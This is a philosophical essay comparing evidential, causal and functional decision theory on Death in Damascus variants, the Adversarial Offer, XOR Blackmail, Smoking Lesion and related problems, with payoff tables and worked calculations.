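Might a follower of EDT change her mind if she deliberated as carefully as Joyce's agent? Khan investigates this with a model by Simon Huttegger, who hoped to make EDT and CDT agree. The underlying idea comes from Ellery Eells. If an act and a prediction have a common cause, that cause can affect the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires. Once she knows those fully, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. (Philosophers call this knowledge a metatickle, after a thought experiment in which a tickle in the little finger tells the agent whether the opaque box is full.)

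In Huttegger's model, she gains this self-knowledge gradually. She shifts her credence toward whichever option EDT rates higher, while her act becomes steadily weaker evidence about the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, she always ends up taking both boxes if her act eventually stops being evidence about the prediction.

Death in Damascus turns out differently. Let *x* be the agent's credence that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and *y* her credence that he is there if she flees. With the payoffs used here, staying is worth 1,000x and fleeing is worth 999 − 1,000y, so staying is better whenever x + y is greater than 0.999. As she stops treating her act as evidence of where Death is, *x* and *y* move toward each other. If they move at the same speed, their sum stays the same, so the option that was better at the start is still better at the end. With a perfect predictor, *x* starts at 0 and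 *y* at 1, so she stays. If Death always finds people who stay but only 99 percent of those who flee, the sum is 0.99, so she flees.

Khan proves this for a class of unstable problems and concludes that EDT agrees with Joyce's version of CDT only on assumptions that seem artificial. The agent would have to start exactly at indifference or reach it by a very particular route. Huttegger's model is also a poor fit for a perfect predictor, because it can leave the agent certain that she will stay in Damascus but only 50 percent confident that Death will be there. He accepts that deliberation may not make her act and the prediction fully independent if the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides.

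### Is it a fault to be indifferent?

The objection to CDT depends on fleeing costing a dollar. When travel is free and Death predicts both choices equally well, followers of EDT and FDT are indifferent too, and Khan cites Harper as someone who would deny that indecision in such a case is a flaw. When fleeing costs a dollar, only the follower of CDT might pay it. Levinstein and Soares grant that when she dies in Aleppo, she would, in the causal sense, have lived if she had stayed. They call this cold comfort, since she knew beforehand that she would die in either city.

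Armendt thinks CDT needs no repair. In his view, it always evaluates the agent's options correctly given her current credences. When her credence that she will stay is 0.9, CDT endorses fleeing, and if she stops deliberating there, fleeing is rational. If she continues and the ranking reverses, the second endorsement doesn't show that the first was a mistake, because she now has new evidence. Similarly, an adviser who keeps receiving relevant news may reasonably keep changing his advice.

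Arntzenius requires the agent to reach equilibrium, and Joyce does too when the agent loses nothing by deliberating, but Armendt doesn't. Deliberation takes time that she could spend on something else, and finding the equilibrium can be very hard when a problem has many options and uneven payoffs. But an agent who recognises that a problem is unstable can predict that further thought would end in a tie, so Armendt recommends that she "just pick". All three versions of CDT can endorse this, although in problems with more than two options she may first have to rule out some that wouldn't be tied for best at equilibrium.

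Armendt developed this defence mainly against Andy Egan's cases, in which critics say that CDT endorses an act the agent expects to turn out badly. He replies that this criticism combines an endorsement based on the agent's initial credences with an intuition based on her later ones. In *Intentions and instability*, Bales (2020) argues instead that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions.

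The defence works well against the complaint that CDT keeps changing its advice, but Levinstein and Soares object instead that deliberation ends with the agent free to pay for a journey that she knows will not save her. Armendt would have to reply that her options are tied, because at equilibrium she is slightly more confident that Death is in Damascus, and this exactly offsets the fare.

A higher fare makes this reply harder to defend. If fleeing costs *c* dollars, the equilibrium credence in staying is (1,000 + c)/2,000. At a fare of $500, that is 0.75, and the options are tied again at $250 each. An agent who decides with a coin weighted to match flees a quarter of the time and loses $125 on average, the largest average loss at any fare. Ordinarily, if someone is indifferent between two options, making one of them $499 worse leads her to prefer the other. In this problem, she becomes more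 confident that Death is in the cheaper city, and the indifference returns. It disappears only when the fare reaches $1,000, the value she places on her life.

A causal decision theorist can say that this is not strange, since someone who is 75 percent confident that Death is in Damascus has good reason to pay $500 to be elsewhere. That is correct if the agent may ignore what fleeing would indicate about where Death is. People disagree about Newcomb's problem over the same question, so a committed two-boxer will not feel refuted.

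A follower of CDT cannot secure the dollar by resolving to break ties in favour of the cheaper option. Joyce permits her to pick staying, but if she knows that she always picks this way, her credence in staying goes to 1. Fleeing is then worth $999, and the options are no longer tied. The tie lasts only as long as she can't foresee how she will break it. Armendt defers the question of how the agent's equilibrium credences are connected to the option she finally takes. A follower of EDT or FDT can know from the outset that she will stay in Damascus, and knowing it gives her no reason to leave.

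## Should you pay to be unpredictable, or take an option that is dominated?

In Death in Damascus, a CDT agent may pay $1 for a journey that won't save her. In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed described a variant in which she refuses to pay a small fee for a 50% chance of survival. *Cheating Death in Damascus* includes this variant under the name Random Coin.

Death again announces that he is coming tomorrow, but this time travel to Aleppo is free. Rhinehart offers to sell the agent a coin for $1, which she can toss to choose her city. The coin is truly indeterministic, with a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Death can foresee whether she will buy it, but he can only guess how it will land. If she doesn't buy it, he predicts perfectly where she will go.

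### What the coin is worth

Let *p* be the agent's credence that Death is in Damascus. A follower of CDT calculates:

- staying: 1,000 × (1 − p)
- fleeing: 1,000 × p
- buying the coin: 1,000 × 0.5 − 1 = 499

A fair toss gives her an even chance of missing Death wherever he is, so the coin is worth $499 after she pays for it, whatever the value of *p*. The values of staying and fleeing always add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more, and CDT never recommends the coin.

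More deliberation doesn't change this. Suppose she becomes sure that she will buy the coin and has no idea where Death is waiting. Each city is then worth $500, and she could save a dollar by going straight to one of them. On Joyce's account, she ends up evenly divided between the two cities and certain that she won't buy the coin, and Death is waiting in whichever city she picks. Even if Rhinehart gave the coin away, it would be worth $500 to her, the same as either city, so she would never strictly prefer it.

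Followers of EDT and FDT also value the coin at $499, but they disagree with CDT about the value of choosing a city without it. Death will be in Damascus if they stay and in Aleppo if they flee, so they value both options at $0 and buy the coin.

She would still buy it from Rhinehart if Death were much less reliable. Suppose he is right with probability *a* about people who choose a city themselves. Staying and fleeing are then each worth 1,000 × (1 − a), and the coin is better when

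499 > 1,000(1 − a), or a > 0.501.

If the predictor is 60 percent accurate, choosing a city is worth $400, and she would pay up to $100 for the coin. If the predictor is perfect, she would pay up to $500.

This calculation works for a follower of FDT only if Death's prediction depends on her algorithm. Levinstein and Soares think it does, even if Death never simulates her and only looks her up in his appointment book. They argue that a reliable book lists Damascus because her decision procedure outputs "stay". They think EDT is right to recommend the coin but does so for the wrong reason, merely because buying it is correlated with survival.

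Levinstein and Soares doubt that even a committed causal decision theorist would refuse the coin if she really met Death. This is a guess about behaviour, and several defenders of CDT reject the judgement behind it.

### Could Death foresee one toss and not the other?

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, accepts that CDT doesn't recommend the coin but denies that buying it is the only rational choice, because an agent can randomise without paying. William Harper wrote that an agent who has deliberated to equilibrium "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". If Harper is right, she can already randomise without Rhinehart's coin. If not, she could toss her own penny instead of spending it.

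This reply is correct if Death can't foresee how she will break the tie. Her own choice would then be worth $500, and a follower of EDT would keep the dollar too. But in Random Coin, Death can predict everything in the story except Rhinehart's coin, so he knows where she will end up unless she buys it, even if she tosses a coin in her head.

Lu doubts that Death could know where the agent's deliberation will lead if she cannot know this herself. Lu argues that Death has no relevant past behaviour to extrapolate from, because the agent has never been in this situation before. Death might instead simulate her thinking, but Lu objects that a simulation would reach the same equilibrium as she does and go no further, because her final act seems random from her point of view.

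The objection to simulation confuses what the agent can foresee with what anyone could foresee. If a deterministic process in her brain breaks the tie, Death can simulate that process too. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, consider an agent that is a deterministic computer program. Anyone with its source code can predict it perfectly, however it works. If following CDT required being unpredictable, no such program could follow it, a conclusion they find unsatisfactory. The agent in Damascus does have to believe that Death knows something about her that she doesn't know herself, but that belief is coherent.

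Extrapolation doesn't need to be as accurate as Lu supposes, since an accuracy of just over 50.1 percent is enough to make the coin worth buying. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program as evidence that people are somewhat predictable even when they try not to be. The program uses data from other players, and by October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 percent more often than it lost.

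Lu also uses two examples of penalty kicks to try to explain why buying the coin seems right. In both, the goalkeeper has saved 99 percent of the penalties he has faced. The kicker has a gadget that gives her an electric shock, which randomises the direction of her kick and leaves a small scar on her hand.

In one version, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's face and muscles until she kicks. Using the gadget is sensible here because the shock makes the information he relies on useless, and CDT recommends it. In the other version, he predicts her kick as soon as she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the kicker shouldn't use the gadget in this version, because nothing she does can change which way he will dive. Death resembles the goalkeeper with closed eyes, and Lu suspects that people who would buy the coin are picturing the one who watches.

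This may be true of some people, but the second penalty is no clearer than the problem it is meant to explain. If the goalkeeper saves 99 percent of penalties with his eyes closed, a kicker who picks a side herself will score about once in a hundred attempts, while one who uses the gadget will score about half the time. The dispute is about whether she should care about this difference. Lu ultimately accepts that followers of CDT will do badly in Ahmed's problem and attributes this to their bizarre situation, just as two-boxers explain their own poor results in Newcomb's problem.

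### Must a causal decision theorist refuse the coin?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz answered Ahmed in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. He separates four cases according to whether Death can foresee how the coin lands and how an undecided agent breaks the tie. With survival worth $1,000 and the coin priced at $1, his average payoffs are:

| What Death can foresee | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
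|---|---|---|
| Neither | $500 | $499 |
| The coin, but not the tie-break | $500 | $0 |
| The tie-break, but not the coin | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

Schwarz concludes that two of the four cases count against EDT. But in both, the follower of CDT benefits from a free and unpredictable way of breaking ties. If a follower of EDT could leave the decision to such a process, she would value that option at $500 and take it too. The case that matters is Ahmed's, in which Death can predict the tie-break but not the coin.

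Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision there. The agent knows that Death has foreseen how her indecision will end, so while she remains undecided she should expect to die. Indecision is therefore worth $0, not the $500 that Brian Skyrms's model would normally give it by averaging the values of her options. Staying, fleeing and buying the coin all look better than that, but she can't settle on any of them. She can't settle on a city because the other then looks better, or on the coin because going straight to a city looks a dollar better. On this account, CDT may not endorse any option.

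He admits that this is "a little awkward" but thinks it has some intuitive appeal. EDT could recommend the coin even if the agent had to give up both arms for it, provided she valued her life highly enough. But if she is confident that she will make that trade, Death's choice of city was not based on a prediction of where she would go, so walking straight to Aleppo gives her a fair chance of surviving with her arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they assume that some option must be rational and see that neither city is.

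Levinstein and Soares consider it unacceptable for a general theory of choice to give no recommendation. Schwarz suggests that even if no state of mind is stable, the agent can rank them by how well she expects to do in each. Deciding to buy the coin ranks highest, so a version of CDT with this extra rule would recommend buying it. In a footnote, Levinstein and Soares say that Random Coin is a counterexample to Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of CDT, and that some other version might recommend the coin.

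The extra rule brings CDT close to EDT. Being certain of staying or of fleeing is worth $0, and being certain of buying the coin is worth $499. EDT gives the three acts the same values. An agent who followed the rule would reason causally whenever deliberation had a stable end, as in Newcomb's problem, and much like a follower of EDT whenever it didn't. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists don't think CDT gets Ahmed's problem wrong, and that he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he finds problematic.

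### Death on Olympus

Levinstein and Soares offer another problem that they think every standard version of CDT fails on. The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death has predicted where she will be and is waiting there. If she is somewhere else, she lives forever, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she talks with the gods afterwards, which she values at $1,501.

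Dying on Olympus is therefore worth $1,501 − $1,001 = $500, and surviving there is worth $1,000 − $1,001 = −$1. The full payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing leaves you with less money than going to either city in every column. The climb costs just enough to ensure this, since a climber who survives is still a dollar worse off than someone who dies in Aleppo.

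A follower of CDT rejects the climb whatever her credences are, because her choice can't affect where Death is. Let *o* be her credence that Death is on Olympus. Climbing is worth 500*o* − (1 − *o*) = 501*o* − 1. Going to Aleppo is worth at least 1,000*o*, because she survives there whenever Death is on Olympus. Aleppo is better by at least 499*o* + 1, which is never less than a dollar. If she is certain she will climb, *o* is 1, and she compares $500 for climbing with $1,000 for either city.

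Causal decision theorists who disagree about unstable problems still agree in rejecting Olympus here. Joyce's agent picks Aleppo or Damascus. An agent who randomises gives Olympus zero probability, because shifting any probability from Olympus to a city would seem better to her. Either way, the agent meets Death and gets $0.

Followers of EDT and FDT climb. They expect to find Death wherever they go, so they compare $500 for climbing with $0 for each city. If Death predicts each destination correctly with probability *a*, climbing is worth 501*a* − 1 and each city is worth 1,000(1 − *a*), so climbing is better when *a* is above about 0.667. Levinstein and Soares again say that only FDT recommends this for the right reason.

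Levinstein and Soares know of one possible exception, Wolfgang Spohn's version of CDT, which recommends one-boxing. In Spohn's model, the agent's intention would influence both her act and Death's prediction. Which column of the table applies would then depend on what she is evaluating, so comparing the options column by column would no longer rule out the climb.

Schwarz's extra rule could be another exception. An agent who is undecided between the two cities expects Death to foresee her choice, so being undecided is worth $0, as is being certain of either city. Being certain of climbing is worth $500. None of these states is stable, so a ranking by expected success puts climbing first. A causal decision theorist who wanted the rule to favour the coin but not the climb would have to exclude dominated options before applying it.

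### Is Olympus a new problem?

Levinstein and Soares set out to test theories on cases with clearer answers than Newcomb's problem. But if we take Damascus away, Olympus has the structure of Newcomb's problem:

| | Death has predicted Aleppo | Death has predicted Olympus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | $500 |

Going to Aleppo corresponds to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and climbing Olympus corresponds to taking one. A prediction of Olympus corresponds to a full box, because it makes both options more valuable. Going to Aleppo is better whichever prediction was made, but people who go there almost always face the prediction that makes both options less valuable.

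A convinced two-boxer will therefore not be persuaded. She will say that a climber, who finds Death on the mountain, could have lived forever in Aleppo, just as a one-boxer could have had another $1,000. With these numbers, the case for climbing is even weaker than the case for one-boxing. By a two-boxer's reckoning, the one-boxer gives up $1,000 and leaves with a million, while the climber gives up $500 and leaves with $500. EDT also favours climbing only if the predictor is more than about 66.7 percent accurate, compared with 50.05 percent for one-boxing.

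In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable, since someone certain that she will take both boxes still thinks she should. Once Damascus is restored, no destination in Olympus is ratifiable. Someone sure of climbing the mountain thinks either city would be better, and someone sure of going to one city thinks the other would be better. So a person who favours two-boxing because it is the only ratifiable choice can't defend avoiding the mountain in the same way, and has to rely on dominance alone.

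A two-boxer need not accept all of CDT's other recommendations. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment holds that Newcomb cases support CDT but that some of Ahmed's examples support EDT, and he proposes a new theory that aims to give the right answer in all of these cases. But someone who takes both boxes because one-boxing is dominated gets no new reason from Olympus to change her mind.

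Random Coin is better evidence in this respect. Neither city dominates the coin, because each city might be worth $0, while the coin is worth $499 in expectation wherever Death is. A two-boxer can therefore buy the coin without giving up the principle that makes her take both boxes, but she has to give up the usual way of calculating causal expected utility in unstable problems.

### Selling boxes to causal decision theorists

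In all these problems, Death is coming whatever the agent does, so a causal decision theorist can say that she is making the best of a bad situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted an example in which a follower of CDT loses money even though she could have walked away. Newcomb's problem isn't one, because a two-boxer who expects the opaque box to be empty won't pay more than $1,000 to play, so she doesn't lose by playing.

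In their Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes priced at $1 each. A buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she did not expect him to take. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he has no way of randomising that she can't foresee.

Whichever box he buys contains money only if the seller was wrong about him, so on average he gets

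0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

A follower of EDT therefore declines. So does a follower of FDT, provided that the seller's prediction depends on his algorithm.

A follower of CDT treats the contents as settled. The seller can't have expected him to take both boxes, so at least one of them is full. His credence that the first is full and his credence that the second is full must therefore add up to at least 1, which means that one of them is at least 0.5. For that box he expects

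0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more, so he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

The seller doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If she is right 51 percent of the time, she can still make a profit by putting slightly more than $2 in the boxes instead of $3. At $2.02, a follower of CDT values one of the boxes at a cent or more above its price, while the seller expects to make about a cent from him. Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, she has an ordinary motive, which is to make money.

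The buyer could try to protect himself by tossing a coin. If the seller can't foresee the result, he would find money at least half the time and make a profit. But under CDT he never strictly prefers tossing the coin, so he could equally well break the tie by alphabetical order, which the seller can predict. If one of the boxes always holds an extra cent, there may be no tie to break. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a seller who empties both boxes if she sees a coin toss. Randomising would then lose him money, so even a buyer who likes to randomise picks a box himself and faces the original problem.

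They then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to call off Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to declining on Tuesday. He now treats his later choice as one more fact to predict, so he expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of deals that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss.

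A causal decision theorist might answer that it is normal for advice to change over time. CDT favours a binding promise to one-box before the predictor scans the agent's brain, and two-boxing afterwards. EDT's advice changes in the same way once the agent looks inside transparent boxes. (*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a different problem with choices over time, in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.) Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that something happens to change the advice in the brain-scan and transparent-box cases, namely the scan or the look inside. Here the prediction was made on Sunday, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. That is a good reply, but the simpler offer avoids the dispute because it involves a single choice.

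### Repairing CDT without giving up dominance

Declining both boxes is not a dominated option, since someone who buys an empty box loses a dollar. So in the Adversarial Offer, as in Random Coin, a two-boxer can follow her intuition about the case without giving up the dominance principle. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for changes to CDT that are consistent with both.

One response is to have the buyer follow the policy he would have committed to before the first decision. He would refuse to pay on Monday, because refusing both offers is a better policy than paying $0.20. This doesn't help with the single offer, where there is no earlier decision. It also gives odd results in other problems. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have chosen on Thursday,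 she takes one box. But if she hadn't had to decide about the peppermint, she would have no earlier decision to look back to, and she would take both boxes.

A more promising change is to have the buyer consider a range of probability distributions, since he has little basis for assigning a precise probability to the first box being empty. The range includes one distribution on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. He evaluates each option using the distribution that is worst for it, then chooses the option with the best result. He declines to buy, because each box has an expected loss under some distribution.

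The same rule works well in Damascus. Suppose the agent's range includes certainty that each possible prediction was made. The lowest values of her options are then:

| Problem | Lowest causal expected values | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus, with a $1 fare | Stay $0, flee −$1 | Stay |
| Random Coin | Either city $0, coin $499 | Buy the coin |
| Adversarial Offer | Either box −$1, neither $0 | Decline |
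| Newcomb's problem | One box $0, both boxes $1,000 | Take both |
| Death on Olympus | Either city $0, climb −$1 | Go to a city |

A cautious causal decision theorist makes the same choices as a follower of FDT in the first three problems, but not in the last two, where FDT recommends a dominated option. The first three problems are therefore evidence against standard CDT, but they don't establish that predictions depend on an agent's algorithm, because she can get the same answers without assuming that they do.

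This caution can also make a buyer turn down a worthwhile offer when there is no predictor. Suppose a seller who knows nothing about the buyer has put $3 in one of the two boxes, and the buyer doesn't know which. If he is equally likely to pick the full box or the empty one, buying a box for $1 would earn him $0.50 on average. A buyer who considers both extreme possibilities and prepares for the worst will decline this offer too.

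## Should you pay a blackmailer whose letter is good news?

Followers of EDT and FDT make the same choices in all the problems with Death. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses XOR Blackmail to separate the two theories. In this problem, EDT's followers give money away because they rely on correlations.

The problem comes from Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, who called it Evidential Blackmail. In their version, an artificial agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance that a scandal will cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read its source code writes to ask for $100 million. The later version replaces the scandal with termites. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house is infested, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, forecasts how the homeowner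 would respond to a letter asking for $1,000, and sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

"XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both. The homeowner learns all this from the letter and believes it. In the LessWrong entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name because this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. Unlike an ordinary blackmailer, the predictor doesn't threaten to do anything, and it didn't put the termites there.

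### Who gets a letter

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

A payer therefore hears from the predictor only when her house is sound, and a refuser only when it is infested. Both kinds of people have termites equally often. If the probability of termites is *p*, their average losses are:

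- payers: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000
- refusers: p × $1,000,000

On average, payers lose (1 − p) × $1,000 more than refusers, where p is the probability of termites. If 1 percent of houses have termites, payers lose $10,990 and refusers lose $10,000, a difference of $990. In the stock-trading version, a refuser loses an average of $600,000, all from the scandal, while a payer loses an average of $100.2 million.

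The predictor profits only from homeowners who would pay. Among 100 of them, one of whom has termites, she can send 99 letters and collect $99,000. Among 100 who would refuse, again with one termite infestation, she can send only one letter, to the homeowner with termites, and it earns her nothing. As Yudkowsky points out, that homeowner gets a free and accurate warning about her house.

### Three answers to "what if I paid?"

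A follower of EDT who has read the letter knows it is true. If she pays, her house has no termites and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays, and she would pay any demand below $1,000,000.

EDT can recommend paying even when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose 1 percent of houses have termites and the predictor forecasts both payers and refusers correctly 99 percent of the time. Someone who receives the letter then has about a 0.01 percent chance of termites if they pay and a 50 percent chance if they refuse. EDT values paying at about −$1,100 and refusing at −$500,000. At this infestation rate, it recommends paying whenever the predictor is right more than about 51.3 percent of the time.

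A follower of CDT reasons that her payment can't remove any termites. Let *q* be her credence in termites after reading the letter. Refusing is worth −$1,000,000 × *q*, and paying is worth $1,000 less, so she refuses. As she becomes sure she will refuse, she also becomes sure she has termites. As in Newcomb's problem, this lowers the value of both options but doesn't change their order.

A follower of FDT also refuses. On her graph, the output of her algorithm affects whether the predictor writes to her, but it has no effect on whether she has termites. She therefore evaluates both outputs with the original probability *p*. Levinstein and Soares calculate:

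- paying: −1,001,000p − 1,000(1 − p)
- refusing: −1,000,000p

The first line mistakenly subtracts the $1,000 payment even when the payer has termites. A payer with termites gets no letter, so she pays nothing and loses only the $1,000,000. The first line should therefore be −1,000,000p − 1,000(1 − p). Refusing is still better unless termites are certain, but its advantage is (1 − p) × $1,000 instead of $1,000.

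The extra $1,000 is part of CDT's calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a follower of each theory who has termites, has refused to pay, and is asked what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT follower thinks she would still have received the letter and still have had termites, so the supposedly infallible predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT follower thinks the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter.

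| Theory | What would be different if she paid | Loss if she paid |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | There would be no termites | $1,000 |
| CDT | The predictor would have been wrong | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | The letter would not have arrived | $1,000,000 |

After the correction, an FDT agent with termites loses $1,000,000 whether her algorithm returns paying or refusing. Refusing does better only in the case where she has no termites, because paying would then bring a $1,000 demand. If she has read the letter and knows that she refuses, she knows she isn't in that case. FDT still counts it, for the same reason that it recommends leaving $1,000 behind when both transparent boxes are full. Someone who rejects that reasoning can still refuse to pay on CDT's grounds.

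### Smoking Lesion and the tickle defence

Critics of EDT have more often used Smoking Lesion, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980. Yudkowsky's example of the binding promise to give up smoking is based on this problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99 percent of people with the lesion and 1 percent of people without it get a fatal cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000.

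If she takes smoking as a sure sign of the lesion and refraining as a sure sign of its absence, EDT assigns $11,000 to smoking and $990,000 to refraining, the same figures as for two-boxing and one-boxing. So EDT recommends giving up a harmless pleasure. CDT recommends smoking because smoking can't give her the lesion. FDT also recommends smoking, because the cancer doesn't depend on what her algorithm returns.

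The tickle defence of EDT applies Eells's point about self-knowledge to this case. The "tickle" is a craving for cigarettes, which the agent can notice before she acts. The craving is evidence that she has the lesion, but among people with the same craving, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who refrain. A follower of EDT who knows her own desires will therefore smoke. Eells used the same argument to conclude that EDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, a conclusion few of today's evidentialists would welcome.

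Yudkowsky and Soares accept the defence, call Smoking Lesion "badly confused", and recommend that philosophers abandon it. The problem works only if the agent chooses without knowing her own desires and is wrong about people like herself. If she lived among followers of EDT, none of them would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion.

Levinstein and Soares prefer XOR Blackmail to Smoking Lesion because the homeowner can know exactly what she wants and the tickle defence still doesn't help her. In Smoking Lesion, the correlation depends on the agent's desires. Termites don't influence the homeowner's desires, and before the letter arrives, she can't infer anything about termites from her willingness to pay. The letter creates the correlation because it arrives only for certain combinations of termites and willingness to pay. Similarly, suppose someone tosses two coins and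 rings a bell only if they land differently. Anyone who hears the bell and sees that one coin landed heads can infer that the other landed tails, although neither coin affects the other. Knowing why the first coin landed heads wouldn't weaken the inference.

Under EDT, the homeowner pays even with perfect self-knowledge. If she knows that she is a payer, the letter alone proves that her house is sound, but she still hands over $1,000 because refusing would indicate termites. Yudkowsky and Soares say that requiring her choice to be ratifiable doesn't help, since paying still looks best to her once she has decided to pay. EDT stops recommending payment only if she assigns paying zero credence, because she then can't evaluate it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Joyce that a theory can't be the correct account of rational choice if it relies on someone else to find the best act and convince the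 agent that she will choose it.

"Cheating Death in Damascus" also describes a problem with no predictor. An agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she needs a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent who is almost sure she will take $1 does so, because taking $100 would be evidence that a ray had hit her. If she had started out expecting to take $100, she would have taken it. An evidentialist can blame her strange initial expectation, but the homeowner ends up paying without any strange beliefs about herself.

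### How an evidentialist can reply

Ahmed defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). According to Weirich's (2015) review of the book, Ahmed argues that EDT yields rational decisions and is simpler than CDT because it doesn't need information about causes. In *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), Ahmed argues that people make better decisions when they think about what their choices reveal rather than what they cause.

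His main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers gain more on average. Its traditional form is a taunt aimed at two-boxers: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, Ahmed and Price (2012) defend it against Arntzenius's case of a predictor who forecasts whether an agent will win her bets. Arntzenius claimed that followers of EDT foreseeably do worse in that case, and Ahmed and Price answer that the case is subtly incoherent. Schwarz, replying to Ahmed, thinks the case shows that the argument proves too much, since followers of CDT consistently get richer if the bets are repeated.

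An evidentialist could use the same taunt to defend paying the predictor. Among people who have read the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Refusers do better only if the comparison also includes people who get no letter, so the argument depends on whether one measures success before or after the letter arrives. A two-boxer can consistently answer that payers and one-boxers both faced luckier circumstances before they chose. Someone who takes one box but refuses to pay needs to explain the difference. FDT's explanation is that the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's reasoning, but the presence of termites doesn't.

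Dominance also seems to favor refusing, since paying costs $1,000 whether or not there are termites. But a dominance argument requires that the presence of termites be independent of paying. Ahmed, in Weirich's account, takes this to mean evidential independence, which fails once the letter has arrived, because paying is then evidence about whether there are termites.

He also attacks the principle that an act is irrational if the agent knows that some other identifiable act would have left her better off. In his example, an opaque box contains $100 if and only if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and a transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before looking inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 if correct and loses $75 if not, while a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. A follower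 of CDT may take both boxes and then bet that the prediction was right, because the predictor is reliable.

| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take both, bet "right" | $100 − $75 = $25 | $0 + $25 = $25 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $100 − $25 = $75 | $0 + $75 = $75 |

Whatever the predictor expected, the second sequence would have paid $50 more. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theorists can't consistently appeal to the principle. Weirich replies that an agent directly controls only the choice in front of her, so the principle can apply to single choices without applying to sequences. Refusing to pay is a single choice, so this reply is enough to defend it.

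Ahmed's Betting on the Past gives more direct support to EDT. Alice must take one of two bets on whether the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if it was and loses $1 if it wasn't. The second wins $1 if it was and loses $10 if it wasn't. So she gains $1 if she takes the second bet and loses $1 if she takes the first. EDT recommends the second bet, while CDT recommends the first because it is $9 better whatever the past was. Ahmed thinks intuition favours the second bet. Even if he is right, this supports counting some correlations with the past, but not all of them, because the past that Alice bets on determines what she does, while the termites have no influence on whether the homeowner pays.

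*The evidentialist's wager* (MacAskill and colleagues, 2021) argues that someone unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct should favour the theory according to which much more is at stake, provided her credences in the two are not very different. This would give an altruist a reason to act on EDT, because many other people's decisions correlate with hers, which raises the stakes according to EDT but not CDT. However, under the same rule, an undecided homeowner should pay the predictor, since $999,000 is at stake according to EDT and $1,000 according to CDT. Anyone who finds paying absurd will want to limit such hedging.

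### Paying to see more red lights

David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news" and said it "commends the ostrich as rational". His example was Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about EDT but chose the wrong example. Philosophers still disagree about whether one-boxing is correct, and FDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory recommend it for reasons other than seeking good news. So one-boxing alone doesn't show that a theory manages the news.

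Their own case, Torture, involves no predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to release him (heads) or torture him (tails). Before doing either, they show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory in between. After heads, each light is green with probability 0.9 and otherwise red. After tails, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red. He is certain that he would make the same choice at every red light. He now sees one and doesn't know which round it is.

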